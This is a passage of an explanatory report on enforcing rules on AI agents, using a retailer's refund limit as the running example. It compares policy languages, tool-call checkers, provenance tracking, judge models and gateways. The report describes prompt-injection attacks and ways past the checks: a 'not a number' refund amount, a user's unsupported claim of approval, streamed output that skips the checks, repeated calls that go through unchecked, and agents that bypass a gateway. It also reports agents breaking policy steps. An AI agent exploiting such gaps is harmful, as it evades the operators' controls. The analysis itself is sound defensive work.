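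These defaults don't cover every failure. If the order record has no "fraud_hold" field, the forbid rule produces an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, according to its documentation. This can let through a refund that the rule should have blocked. An error in a permit rule is fairly harmless because it can only block a refund. Rego has a similar problem: a condition such as "not under a fraud hold" succeeds when the field is missing. If the company supplies a schema that marks the field as optional, Cedar's validator can catch the problem beforehand by flagging any rule that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists. It can't help if the schema lists the field as always present and the order system then fails to send it.

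### What each language gives up

Cedar's designers left out general loops, stored state and any contact with files or networks. These limits let software analyse a whole set of rules before anyone deploys it. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that the analyser turns the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check, for example, whether the new rules would allow any request that the old ones would refuse. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes this translation as sound, complete and decidable. Roughly, this means that the solver can always reach an answer, misses no real differences between the sets of rules and reports only real ones.

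This helps catch edits that look safe but loosen a rule. In an example from AWS, a rule grants bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An author adds a second condition, so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount that the old rule refused. The analyser reports that the new rules are more permissive.

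Rego gives up that guarantee so that its rules can do more. A Rego rule can add up a list of earlier refunds or call a web service during evaluation. Cedar can't add up a list, so the enforcement point has to calculate the total and pass it in. This is a minor drawback for the refund rule, but it moves part of the rule into ordinary code that Cedar's analyser never examines.

The analyser, like the automatic checks on model-written rules, can't detect a limit that differs from the one its author meant. The sample policy in AWS's guide is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. A test at exactly the limit would reveal the mistake.

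### Why a list of permitted tools is not enough

The simplest exact rule checks only the tool's name. For example, it can let the returns chatbot use "issue_refund" and block the coding assistants, which have no use for it. But this rule would also let the chatbot refund €18,000 to any card. A €200 ceiling limits the size of each loss, but the money could still go to a stranger, so the rule has to check the recipient too.

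The recipient matters because of the confused-deputy problem, in which an agent with a valid permission reads text from someone without that permission and uses its own authority to follow the instructions in it. A prompt injection can cause this. Checking the agent's identity doesn't help, because the request does come from the returns chatbot, which is allowed to issue refunds.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) looks for this weakness in the public code of three widely used agent-building kits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. Developers can add such a check themselves. The audit did not cover what Stripe's remote servers may do.

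Mellafe Zuvic's answer is ScopeGate, a checker between the model and its tools. It asks these questions in order and refuses the call at the first failure:

1. Does the policy list this tool?
2. Is every restricted argument, such as the account to be paid, on the list of allowed values?
3. Is the amount an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling?
4. If the tool requires an idempotency key, is there one? This is an identifier that lets a payment system recognise a repeat of the same request.

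The code also rejects the call if the check hits an error. The operator writes the list of allowed values in the settings, and no model may supply them, even while someone is drafting the policy. If a model could add to the list, the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list.

In the main demonstration, a simulated compromised model asked to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change in a mock payment system, and ScopeGate refused the identical call. The other tests were small:

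| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the check | None allowed |
| 40 rounds with a model that saw each refusal and tried again | 29 unauthorised attempts, none allowed |
| 10 legitimate requests | None refused |
| 10 runs in which the model Latam-GPT requested an unauthorised payout | All 10 refused |

The prepared attempts had already exposed a mistake in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which tested whether the refund amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for which every such comparison is false, so a refund of that "amount" passed. The current version instead requires the amount to be within the permitted range.

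These results are good evidence that comparing a payee with a fixed list works, as expected. They are much weaker evidence of how often ScopeGate would block legitimate requests. A checker that wrongly refused one legitimate request in ten would still have about a 35% chance of passing a test of ten. The same researcher also wrote both the checker and the prepared attacks. A merchant's payout account fits on a fixed list, but a refund has to go to the original card, which differs for every order, so the enforcement point has to look it up each time.

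### Rules that need a memory

ScopeGate and the Rego and Cedar rules above apply their ceilings to each call separately, so three €200 refunds on one order would pass, for a total of €600. An idempotency key stops an accidental repeat, but separate requests can carry different keys.

In Cedar, the fix is to replace the condition on the amount with "resource.refunded + context.amount <= 20000". The first €200 refund still passes. When the second is requested, the payment records show €200 already refunded, so the sum is €400 and the engine refuses. The rule doesn't store the running total, so it depends on payment records that are up to date. If two requests arrive at the same moment and the engine checks both against a total of zero, both will pass, unless the payment system reserves the first amount as soon as the engine allows it.

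*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, an enforcement system with built-in memory. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an agent acts, FORGE evaluates rules written in Datalog against this history. A "deny" overrides an "allow", as in Cedar, but the operator chooses what happens when neither applies.

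One of their rules for coding agents adds up the lines of code that an agent has changed since the last security scan, and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000. A refund limit can take the same form:

```
Deny(a) :-
    Refund(a, order, amount),
    earlier = sum x : { PastRefund(_, order, x) },
    earlier + amount > 20000.
```

The rule denies action "a" if it is a refund and the earlier refunds on that order plus this one exceed €200. The underscore stands for each refund's own identifier. Datalog stores facts as a set, without duplicates, so if the records lacked identifiers, two earlier €200 refunds on the same order would count as one.

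A history also lets rules depend on the order of actions. Another FORGE rule stops a coding agent from publishing its changes until a scan has passed after every edit. A scan that the agent ran before editing doesn't count.

Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so they can trace influence through any number of steps. An event is tainted if it contains untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Suppose one of the retailer's agents reads customers' emails and passes requests to a second agent that issues refunds. The second agent sees only a message from the first agent, but the graph shows that the card number came from a customer's email, which is untrusted input. The record of where a piece of data came from is called its provenance.

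The payment records are still a better source than the graph for enforcing a limit on each order. FORGE evaluates an action against the history of the current session, while the payment records also include refunds from earlier conversations and refunds made by staff. A FORGE rule can call outside data sources, so the company could use the payment records together with the graph.

### How FORGE performed

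Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They ran three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with and without FORGE, for a total of 1,968 runs in each condition. The models had the company's rules in their prompts in both conditions, but FORGE still blocked at least one action in 68 of the 600 airline runs and 131 of the 1,368 retail runs. Of the blocked calls, 24 would have sent a retail refund to the wrong place.

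Blocking an action usually didn't make the task fail, because each refusal from FORGE comes with an explanation and the agent can try another way. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. These scores don't measure compliance. In 17 of the retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer, which the rules prohibit, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

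In a smaller test, five specialised agents answered questions about drug side effects, and each new session needed a supervisor's approval before an agent could query a database of drug labels. Over 15 runs (three questions, five runs each), the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it. Every run reached the correct answer in both conditions.

The test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with hidden malicious instructions, shows the downside of provenance rules. It ran GPT-4o five times through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. In all three conditions below, the software repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

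| Rules enforced | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text, and no disclosure of confidential data to uncleared recipients | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check the source of each argument, and whether the user asked for this kind of action | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strictest rules kept the agent from doing most tasks, since almost any useful work involves reading something from outside. Checking individual arguments was nearly as secure and allowed almost twice as many tasks, but it still lowered task completion by about 21 percentage points. FORGE had blocked some of the attacks counted as successful. Excluding those, the attack success rate was 0.3% under the strictest rules and 0.2% under the argument rules. In all the remaining cases, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final answer,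 which involves no tool call.

FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The second condition is difficult to meet even in the paper's own rules. The retail rules take the original payment method from the order system, which is reliable, but in the airline rules, a customer's confirmation of a change must be inferred from the conversation. Any confirmation that fed into the agent's context counts, even if it concerned a different reservation.

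Palumbo and colleagues also had a model translate the airline rules into Datalog five times. On three tasks not used in the translation, the translations' success rates ranged from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 100% for the handwritten rules. The worst translation blocked a legitimate cancellation in all five of its runs. Every cancellation in the examples used to check the translations broke the rules, so those checks could not reveal the mistake.

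### Trusted data used for the wrong purpose

A provenance check tests whether a value came from a trusted source, but a trusted source can also contain the wrong value. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. There is no attack and the directory is trustworthy, so a provenance check alone would allow the email. In the refund example, the customer's profile might list an expired card alongside the one that paid for the lamp, and the check would accept either card.

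*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, which adds a second comparison. It first turns the user's request into an "intent contract", a short structured list of what the user authorised, such as the action, recipient and file. A directory of aliases translates phrases like "my manager" into addresses. Any argument that determines whom or what the call reaches must then match the contract or appear in the request, and must also come from an acceptable source.

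The authors tested this on 50 calls with a trusted but unauthorised value, together with 50 legitimate tasks.

| Check | Unauthorised calls executed | Legitimate tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Value must appear word for word in the request | 0 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The word-for-word check is the paper's simplified version of CaMeL, an earlier design by other researchers, so its result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself. All 16 tasks it rejected used an alias for a person or a web service. People often use aliases such as "my manager", so a check that can't handle them would be very annoying to work with.

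Of the 200 attacks in the main set, 101 succeeded against provenance alone and 24 succeeded against IntentFlow. All 24 changed the content of a message, file or calendar event but not its destination, so IntentFlow doesn't prevent harmful text from reaching the intended recipient.

Almost all the facts in these tests were supplied in advance. The benchmark provided the correct intent contracts and marked which documents contained injected text. The researchers wrote the alias directory by hand and declared which arguments needed the strict check. When they tried to identify those arguments automatically, on 150 arguments from six outside products, they missed 25.9% of those that needed the check. They also had a model write the contracts for 400 tasks. This changed no decisions, but they acknowledge that these tasks were not a demanding test of that step.

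The prepared facts were wrong in two of the 50 unauthorised calls, where the contract listed the attacker's web address as authorised. A simpler check that compared arguments only with the contract let both calls through. IntentFlow blocked them because it also looked up the address in a separate register. Relying on the register can also make legitimate requests fail. In another test, 16 of 30 failed because IntentFlow couldn't resolve or match the address. Asking the user to confirm reduced the failures to two, assuming that users always answer correctly.

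The user's intention is the wrong standard for the refund rule. A customer may want the refund sent to a new card and type its number into the chat. IntentFlow would treat that number as authorised because the customer wrote it. The company's rule exists partly to limit what customers can obtain, so the code still has to compare the card number with the payment record.

### Using a model only to extract facts

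Outside a benchmark, someone or something has to produce the facts that IntentFlow's authors took as given. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, assign part of this job to a language model but don't let it make the decision. Their system, ActGov, produces facts in three ways:

- Software reads some directly, such as whether the tool sends data outside the company.
- A model chooses others from a fixed list. It might classify the source of an argument as "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content" or "unknown", and its role as "payment payee".
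- Software combines these into further facts with simple logic.

Fixed rules then determine whether an action is allowed. For instance, one rule denies any action outside the task's permissions, and another denies any action whose target comes from untrusted content. Before deployment, a model drafts the rules, a solver searches for combinations of facts that would break a stated security requirement, and administrators review the result. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-generated policies would rule out this process. The ban seems too strict for a draft that people check, but it is sensible for values that nobody reviews, such as a list of approved payees.

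ActGov's authors tested it with four models. The table gives the range across the models, using tasks held back from the rule-writing stage.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with ActGov | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with ActGov |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 3.1–6.9%; 0% | 65.3–87.8%; 61.2–75.5% |
| AgentDyn, with longer and less predictable tasks | 3.6–11.1%; 0.4–0.7% | 46.7–76.7%; 43.3–66.7% |

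On AgentDojo, each model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 4 to 14 percentage points, in exchange for eliminating attacks that had succeeded less than 7% of the time. That loss is worth accepting for payments, where one successful attack can cost far more than many failed tasks, but not for summarising meetings.

Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers reduces what can go wrong. Injected text can no longer persuade the system to make an exception to a rule, because the rules don't take that text as input. But the model still has to read text that an attacker may have written. If it labels an attacker's account as one the user asked for, the solver will allow the payment, because it takes the labels as given and can't detect the error. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the labels, so the low attack rates are only indirect evidence that the model usually labeled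 correctly.

The company can avoid this risk for the refund rule by looking up the original card in its payment records. A model is worth using only for facts that no system records, such as whether a customer's message asks for a refund.

ActGov's rules also transferred badly to unfamiliar work. With the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, rules developed on AgentDyn let the agent complete 60% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, while rules developed on AgentDojo let it complete only 10%. No attacks succeeded under the AgentDojo rules, mainly because those rules blocked so much. A company that gives an agent new tools should therefore expect to extend and retest the rules first, or they will block most of the agent's ordinary work.

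## Rules that need judgement: classifiers and judge models

A rule needs judgement when two requests can match in every recorded field and yet only one complies, because they differ in what a text means. One example is the rule that no chatbot may claim to be human. A chatbot that says "Yes, I'm Jane" breaks this rule, but one that says "Jane is only the name on this chat, I'm an AI" does not. An engine can't check this rule by comparing values, as it can with the refund limit.

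Such rules are common in customer service. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) sorted the 121 requirements in the airline, retail and telecom rulebooks of τ²-Bench by what a checker would have to read. Only 15 could be checked using just the tool call's arguments and some arithmetic. Some of the other 106 don't need a language model either. Of the 28 retail requirements, 14 depend only on an earlier lookup, such as whether an order is still pending, and an enforcement point can do that lookup itself. The other 14 depend at least partly on the conversation. For example, the agent must list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

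A company can sometimes avoid having to interpret a customer's reply by changing the interface. If the customer presses a "Confirm" button, an exact rule can check for the recorded click. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer implies that it is human still requires interpretation.

### Classifiers and judges compared

Companies mostly use two kinds of model to enforce rules that need judgement. A content classifier is a small model that scores a text or image against fixed categories, such as hate speech. A judge model reads a rule written in prose and returns a verdict.

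| | Content classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One text or image, sometimes with the message before it | The rule, the conversation, and the proposed answer or tool call |
| Output | A score for each category | Usually "allow" or "deny", with a reason |
| Adjusting strictness | Move the threshold, the score at which the software blocks | Reword the rule |
| Adding a rule | Collect labelled examples and retrain | Write a sentence |
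| Consistency | The same text normally gets the same score until someone updates the model | The verdict may differ between runs, and between wordings of one rule |

Suppose the retailer decides that its chatbots must not advise customers on rewiring lamps. No standard classifier has a category for that, but a judge model can apply the rule as soon as someone writes it. A quick edit to the rule can also change verdicts on cases its author never considered, so each edit should go through a fixed set of test cases first.

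Some models combine features of classifiers and judge models. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses Kev, an open-source "decision model" that reads yes-or-no questions written in prose and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The company can edit the questions, as with a judge model, and set a probability threshold, as with a classifier.

### Google's semantic governance policies

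Google released a judge of this kind as a preview in November 2026, called semantic governance policies. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's one rule is that, before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority".

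Google Cloud's documentation describes the sequence for each proposed tool call:

1. The agent's request to its model passes through Google's Agent Gateway and carries a token that identifies the agent.
2. The model proposes a tool call. The gateway intercepts this response on its way back, looks up the rules for that agent, and sends them to the policy engine with the proposed call and the chat history.
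3. A language model in the engine makes two comparisons. It checks whether the call fits what the user asked for, and whether it complies with the rules. The call must pass both.
4. If it passes, the response reaches the agent unchanged. If it fails, the engine replaces it with a denial message, so the harness never receives a tool call to run. The verdict and the judge's reason go into a log.

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
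|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The address is inside the company |
| Email them to an outside investor, copying a personal Gmail account | Deny | It breaks the rule |
| Delete the drafts in a "Forecasts" folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Deny | The user never asked for this |

A Cedar rule could compare the recipients with a list, but it could not distinguish an email containing unreleased results from one arranging lunch. It would therefore have to block all outside email from this agent or none of it. The judge is useful here because it can assess the message's content.

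It is much less suitable for establishing facts. In another Google Cloud example, a marketing campaign needs a manager's explicit approval before it can start. A user writes that a vice-president has reviewed the brief and approved the $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the call because the conversation documents an approval. The only evidence is the claim of the user, who wants the campaign to run. A customer could claim staff approval for a refund in the same way, so the exact rules should continue to handle approvals.

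The same guidance tells rule writers to use hard numbers and the tools' own vocabulary, because a model handles "$50 limit" better than "reasonable". One of its example rules allows cloud servers in two named regions for at most 72 hours. Someone who has made a rule that precise could write it in Cedar and get the same answer every time. Because prose is less reliable, it is worth using only for the part of a rule that stays vague.

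Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. She recommends a dry run before enforcement and other controls alongside the judge. Facts that a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, should go into the agent's system instructions. Someone who edits those instructions can therefore change how the judge applies a rule without editing the rule.

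In a dry run, the engine judges every call and logs its verdict but blocks nothing. Staff can read the denials to find the legitimate requests among them. To find violations that the judge missed, they also need to read a sample of the calls it allowed. Because verdicts vary, they should also submit some requests several times. A request that the judge allows in eight runs out of ten will cause intermittent failures that are hard to diagnose later.

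### The gap for streamed output

Many chatbots stream their answers, sending text piece by piece as the model writes it. Google's engine does not evaluate streamed responses. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed model call produces either no verdict or an error, and the fix is to configure the agent to call its model without streaming. A developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could therefore accidentally bypass the engine's checks.

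A gateway should be able to close this gap for tool calls. A tool call does nothing until the harness runs it, so the gateway could pass the text along and hold back only the call until a judge model has checked all of it. Text meant for a person is harder to check in time. A check that needs the whole answer must delay all of it, which defeats the purpose of streaming. A check on partial text can cut an answer short, but by then the customer has read the beginning, and a few words such as "Yes, I'm Jane" can be enough to break the rule.

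The engine would not catch that sentence even without streaming, because it evaluates only proposed tool calls. Google's separate scanner, Model Armor, checks prompts and responses for things like hate speech and personal data. The retailer would still need its own check on answers to enforce the rule against claiming to be human.

### What judges add in tests

Google's documentation gives no error rates. Two research systems from the second half of 2026 have published results, both on τ²-Bench with simulated customers.

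PolicyGuide, which Kang and colleagues released in August, uses a language model to convert a company's policy into a flow chart before the agent goes live. Each time the customer writes, a second model determines how far each request has progressed through the chart and gives the agent its next step. The main comparison used GPT 5.4 for both roles. The baselines were the same agent with no checks and with PolicyGuard, the team's earlier system, which judges only tool calls that change records.

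| Measure | System | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all four attempts | No check | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| | PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| | PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| Success where the agent should make a change | No check | 43.3% | 79.2% | 18.0% |
| | PolicyGuide | 58.7% | 79.9% | 84.9% |
| Success where the agent should refuse | No check | 86.5% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
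| | PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 96.4% | 89.5% |

Nearly all of PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard comes from telecom tasks. These tasks are mostly troubleshooting, in which the agent talks a customer through settings on a phone. The agent can skip a step without making a tool call that PolicyGuard would check. The retail differences and PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on airline tasks are small enough to be chance.

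Kang and colleagues don't count false refusals directly. Agents completed more of the permitted changes with PolicyGuide than without it, so any wrongful refusals did not outweigh the help. Of 160 telecom runs, 18 failed, and ten of those failures involved a wrongful refusal, in which PolicyGuide told the agent to pass the customer to a human although the policy allowed a repair. On a stricter count of the same 160 runs, which required the right outcome and every step in the right order, 56.2% succeeded with PolicyGuide and 17.5% without it.

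PolicyGuide advises the agent more than it enforces rules. It removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message and sends the agent a correction, but if the agent immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. In a stress test, all 13 immediate repeats went through. If the checking model fails, the agent continues without the check.

The October paper *Think Before You Act* describes JevAct, a "decision gate" that handles exact rules and judgement separately. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into code and yes-or-no questions. At runtime, the code checks whatever can be settled from the records, and Kev answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev assigns "yes" a probability of 5% or less. The agent gets feedback on a flagged call and may revise it twice, after which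 the next attempt goes through unchecked.

The baseline was the same agent without the gate, with three attempts at each task. On telecom tasks, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On airline tasks, four of six agents improved by that measure and two got worse. On BFCL, a test of tool use with no written policy, all nine improved, by between 0.1 and 9.6 points. The telecom result may be fragile, because it disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

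The exact checks in code seem to account for most of the improvement on airline tasks. In a single round of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 50% without the gate, 57.1% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. These figures are rough because they come from only one round.

*Think Before You Act* gives more information about false alarms than PolicyGuide's evaluation does. The researchers had 260 airline tool calls with known answers, 101 wrong and 159 right. Kev's questions flagged 32 of the wrong calls and two of the right ones. Of the wrong calls, 42 broke no rule that the questions covered, because the questions were about the airline's policy and not the customer's request. Google's separate comparison with the user's request is meant for such cases.

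### Errors by language, subject and deployment

JevAct also has a check for agents that give up on a customer too early. The researchers used it in the telecom deployment but switched it off in the airline one, where the same judge flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that had ended correctly.

Language has a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026), which tested moderation systems in eleven languages, found that one classifier tended to miss less hate speech in languages where it raised more false alarms (the rank correlation between the two error rates was −0.91). The classifier caught implicit hate largely through words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused its false alarms. A company that sets one threshold on English data could therefore block harmless text from speakers of one language while failing to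 protect speakers of another from hate speech.

The study also tested three models built to screen requests to AI systems. One scored between 0.54 and 0.73, depending on the language, at separating implicit hate from harmless look-alikes. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. These models were not built to moderate hate speech, so the scores are weak evidence of their normal performance. The scores are still relevant to a company that buys a general safety classifier and applies it to its own rule.

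*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reached a milder conclusion, that safeguards were usually only slightly weaker outside English. Human reviewers assessed the answers of whole models. Protection was strongest for intellectual property and weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The paper also tried a language model as the evaluator and found that the model still needed human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

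*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual classifier, warns that a classifier can score well in English and much worse in other languages, because training never exercised its decision boundary in those languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language would help, but perhaps not enough. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) proposes that some failures are specific to particular prompts in particular languages. If so, a single correction per language cannot remove them.

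### When violations are rare

Even when a check has low error rates, most of its blocks can be mistakes if few requests break the rule. Suppose that 0.1% of the retailer's 1,000,000 daily requests break a rule, and that a check blocks 90% of these and 0.5% of the rest. Each day it would block 900 requests correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so about 85% of its blocks would be mistakes.

| | Breaks a rule | Legitimate | Total |
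|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Let through | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,895 blocks are right, or about 15%. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that break a rule, *c* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it flags, then:

share of blocks that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

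When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. If staff spent two minutes reviewing each block, they would need about 197 hours a day.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many violations. In the 260 airline calls, 39% of which were violations, 32 of Kev's 34 flags (94%) were right. With the same error rates but violations in only 0.1% of calls, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two false alarms, but the share of correct flags would certainly fall as violations became rarer. A buyer should ask a vendor for the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic and ignore the share of correct flags on a test set.

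A second check can examine only the requests that the first one flagged. It would process 5,895 requests a day instead of 1,000,000, so it can be a larger, slower judge. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real violations and clears 90% of the false alarms. The number of legitimate requests blocked falls to about 500, but 45 more violations get through. The second check can't catch the 100 violations that the first one missed.

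This depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. *Think Before You Act* cites other researchers' finding that a decision model and ordinary judge models tend to err on the same cases. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, about three in four blocks would still be wrong.

Violations cluster, so a company can set separate thresholds for different deployments. Suppose the retailer's returns and complaints chatbots handle 50,000 of the requests and account for 800 of the 1,000 violations. The company makes the check more sensitive for those two, so that it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1%. It makes the check less sensitive everywhere else, so that it catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%. These figures are invented, but one classifier could plausibly produce both pairs of rates at different thresholds.

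| Arrangement | Violations stopped | Violations missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, one threshold | 900 | 100 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Second check clears 90% of false alarms | 855 | 145 | 500 | 63% |
| Second check clears 50% of false alarms | 855 | 145 | 2,498 | 26% |
| One check, separate thresholds | 900 | 100 | 967 | 48% |

Separate thresholds stop as many violations in total as the single one, with about a fifth of the wrongful blocks. However, in the quieter deployments the check now misses 60 violations instead of 20. That trade-off is acceptable for rude language but a bad idea for leaks of customer data, where the company may prefer to tolerate the extra false alarms.

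The company also needs data to choose each threshold. In the quieter deployments, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about two violations, far too few to estimate what share of violations the check catches. So the company would have to write test violations itself, in each language its customers use.

### One judge for every deployment

All these figures apply only when nobody is trying to get past the check. The detection rate of a classifier or judge model falls when people adapt to it, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic is an upper estimate of the rate for determined users.

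Sharing one judge makes this worse. If the retailer's 32 deployments outside bought software all use the same judge, a weakness that someone discovers through the returns chatbot probably exists in the invoice agent too, even though the two have different tools and different stakes. But the company needs to repair the weakness only once, and it can notice the problem in the logs of any of the 32 deployments.

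When deployments share a judge, its owner's mistakes and its supplier's updates affect all of them. JevAct's threshold of 5% suited the largest version of Kev, which caught 21 of 69 wrong calls among the shorter test inputs. A smaller version caught eight at the same threshold, and 16 when the threshold was raised to 10%, still without any false alarms. On longer inputs, the smaller version caught two of 32 wrong calls, and changing the threshold didn't help. A company that swaps its judge for a cheaper one would therefore weaken enforcement in every deployment, especially those with long conversations. It should do a dry run and set new thresholds for each deployment, as it would for a new set of rules.

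Google's product can be used centrally because one engine can serve agents in many projects. Rules can differ for each agent or tool, but the engine returns only "allow" or "deny", with no score on which to set a threshold. The comparison with the user's request is either on or off for all the traffic that a gateway sends through the same connection to the engine. Such a judge is a reasonable additional check on what agents write and whom they write to. The refund tool's exact limit should still apply whatever the judge's verdict, so that a customer can't obtain more than €200 without approval even if the judge wrongly allows a request.

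## Choosing where to check, and getting one rule to every deployment

An enforcement point can apply a rule only if it receives the facts the rule depends on and can act before the request takes effect. The refund limit needs an amount and a payment record. The rule against claiming to be human needs the chatbot's answer, and the AI notice needs space on the customer's screen. No single place in a company's systems provides all of these.

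| Place | Information available | What it can change | Who controls it | What a new deployment must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code or harness | The whole session, including the user's words and the agent's memory | Requests, tool calls and answers | The team that builds the deployment | Add the check to every path that runs a tool, and maintain it |
| Shared gateway | The tool or model traffic that passes through it | That traffic | A central team | Send its traffic to the gateway's address |
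| Model supplier's cloud | Calls to that supplier's models, or actions in its products | Whatever the supplier's settings allow | The supplier, with some settings for the customer | Use an account or product under the central settings |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | It can block them | Whoever runs the machine | Run on a machine that has the monitor |
| User interface | What the user types and what appears on screen | Labels, notices and buttons | The team that builds the interface | Use the approved chat window |

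*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, compares the first four places. It rates the operating system as the hardest to bypass, followed by the gateway and then application code. It reverses that order for how well each can interpret an action. These ratings are judgements unsupported by measurements, but the trade-off is plausible because the best information about an action's purpose is in the software that an attacker or a careless developer can most easily change.

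### Application code

A check in the harness can compare a proposed email with the user's original request. It can also cover tools that use no shared service, such as a command on the local machine or a direct database connection. But someone has to install it in each deployment. Agent-building kits such as LangChain offer hooks that run before each tool call, but the check may miss a tool that a developer adds later or calls by another path.

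*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* also treats the software around the model as possibly compromised, which is hard to reconcile with putting the check inside that software. The retailer runs the harness for 26 of its deployments. If the retailer relied on application code alone, its central team would need every development team to keep its own copy of the check working.

### Two gateways of 2026

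A shared gateway moves the check out of the development team's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents one such design in Amazon's service for running agents. A company puts its Cedar rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to one or more gateways, where it allows or denies each tool request.

The engine can also use information that plain Cedar rules lack. In June, AWS announced that rules can use scores from Amazon's content classifiers (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Companies can also write rules in Dogwood, an open-source language whose rules can refer to earlier actions in the same session, for example to keep a running total under a budget. A Dogwood rule could therefore stop two €200 refunds on one order in one conversation. But like FORGE's history, Dogwood's memory covers only one session, so enforcing the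 limit across sessions still requires the payment records.

AgentCore's engine checks only the traffic that goes through its gateways, so an agent with its own password for the payment system could call that system directly. Okta, which sells login and identity systems, addresses this problem with its Agent Gateway. According to Okta, when an agent calls a tool through the gateway, the gateway validates the agent and the user behind it, applies the policies for that agent, and obtains a short-lived credential. If the retailer also withdraws the agent's permanent passwords, the payment system will refuse calls the agent makes outside the gateway.

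This design needs no changes to an agent's code, so it can cover purchased agents when they call the company's own tools. Okta says companies buy 76% of their AI applications, although it has an interest in a high figure.

Both gateways sit between agents and tools, so they can check only what passes between the two. Anthony (2026) reports in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* that Ric Smith, Okta's president of products and technology, says full visibility takes two positions, one in front of the model to capture the conversation and one behind it to capture the proposed actions. A gateway in front of the refund tool never receives a chatbot's answer to a customer, because the answer is not a tool call. To check answers, the retailer needs a second gateway between its harnesses and its models, where Google's semantic governance engine works.

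### Closing the routes around a gateway

An agent can bypass a gateway unless the company blocks the other routes, which it can do where the agents run. Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of machines. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes blocking all outgoing connections from an agent except those to the service that looks up network addresses, the agent gateway and one model supplier. The passwords for the tools stay behind the gateway, so even an attacker who completely controls the agent has no direct route to the tools.

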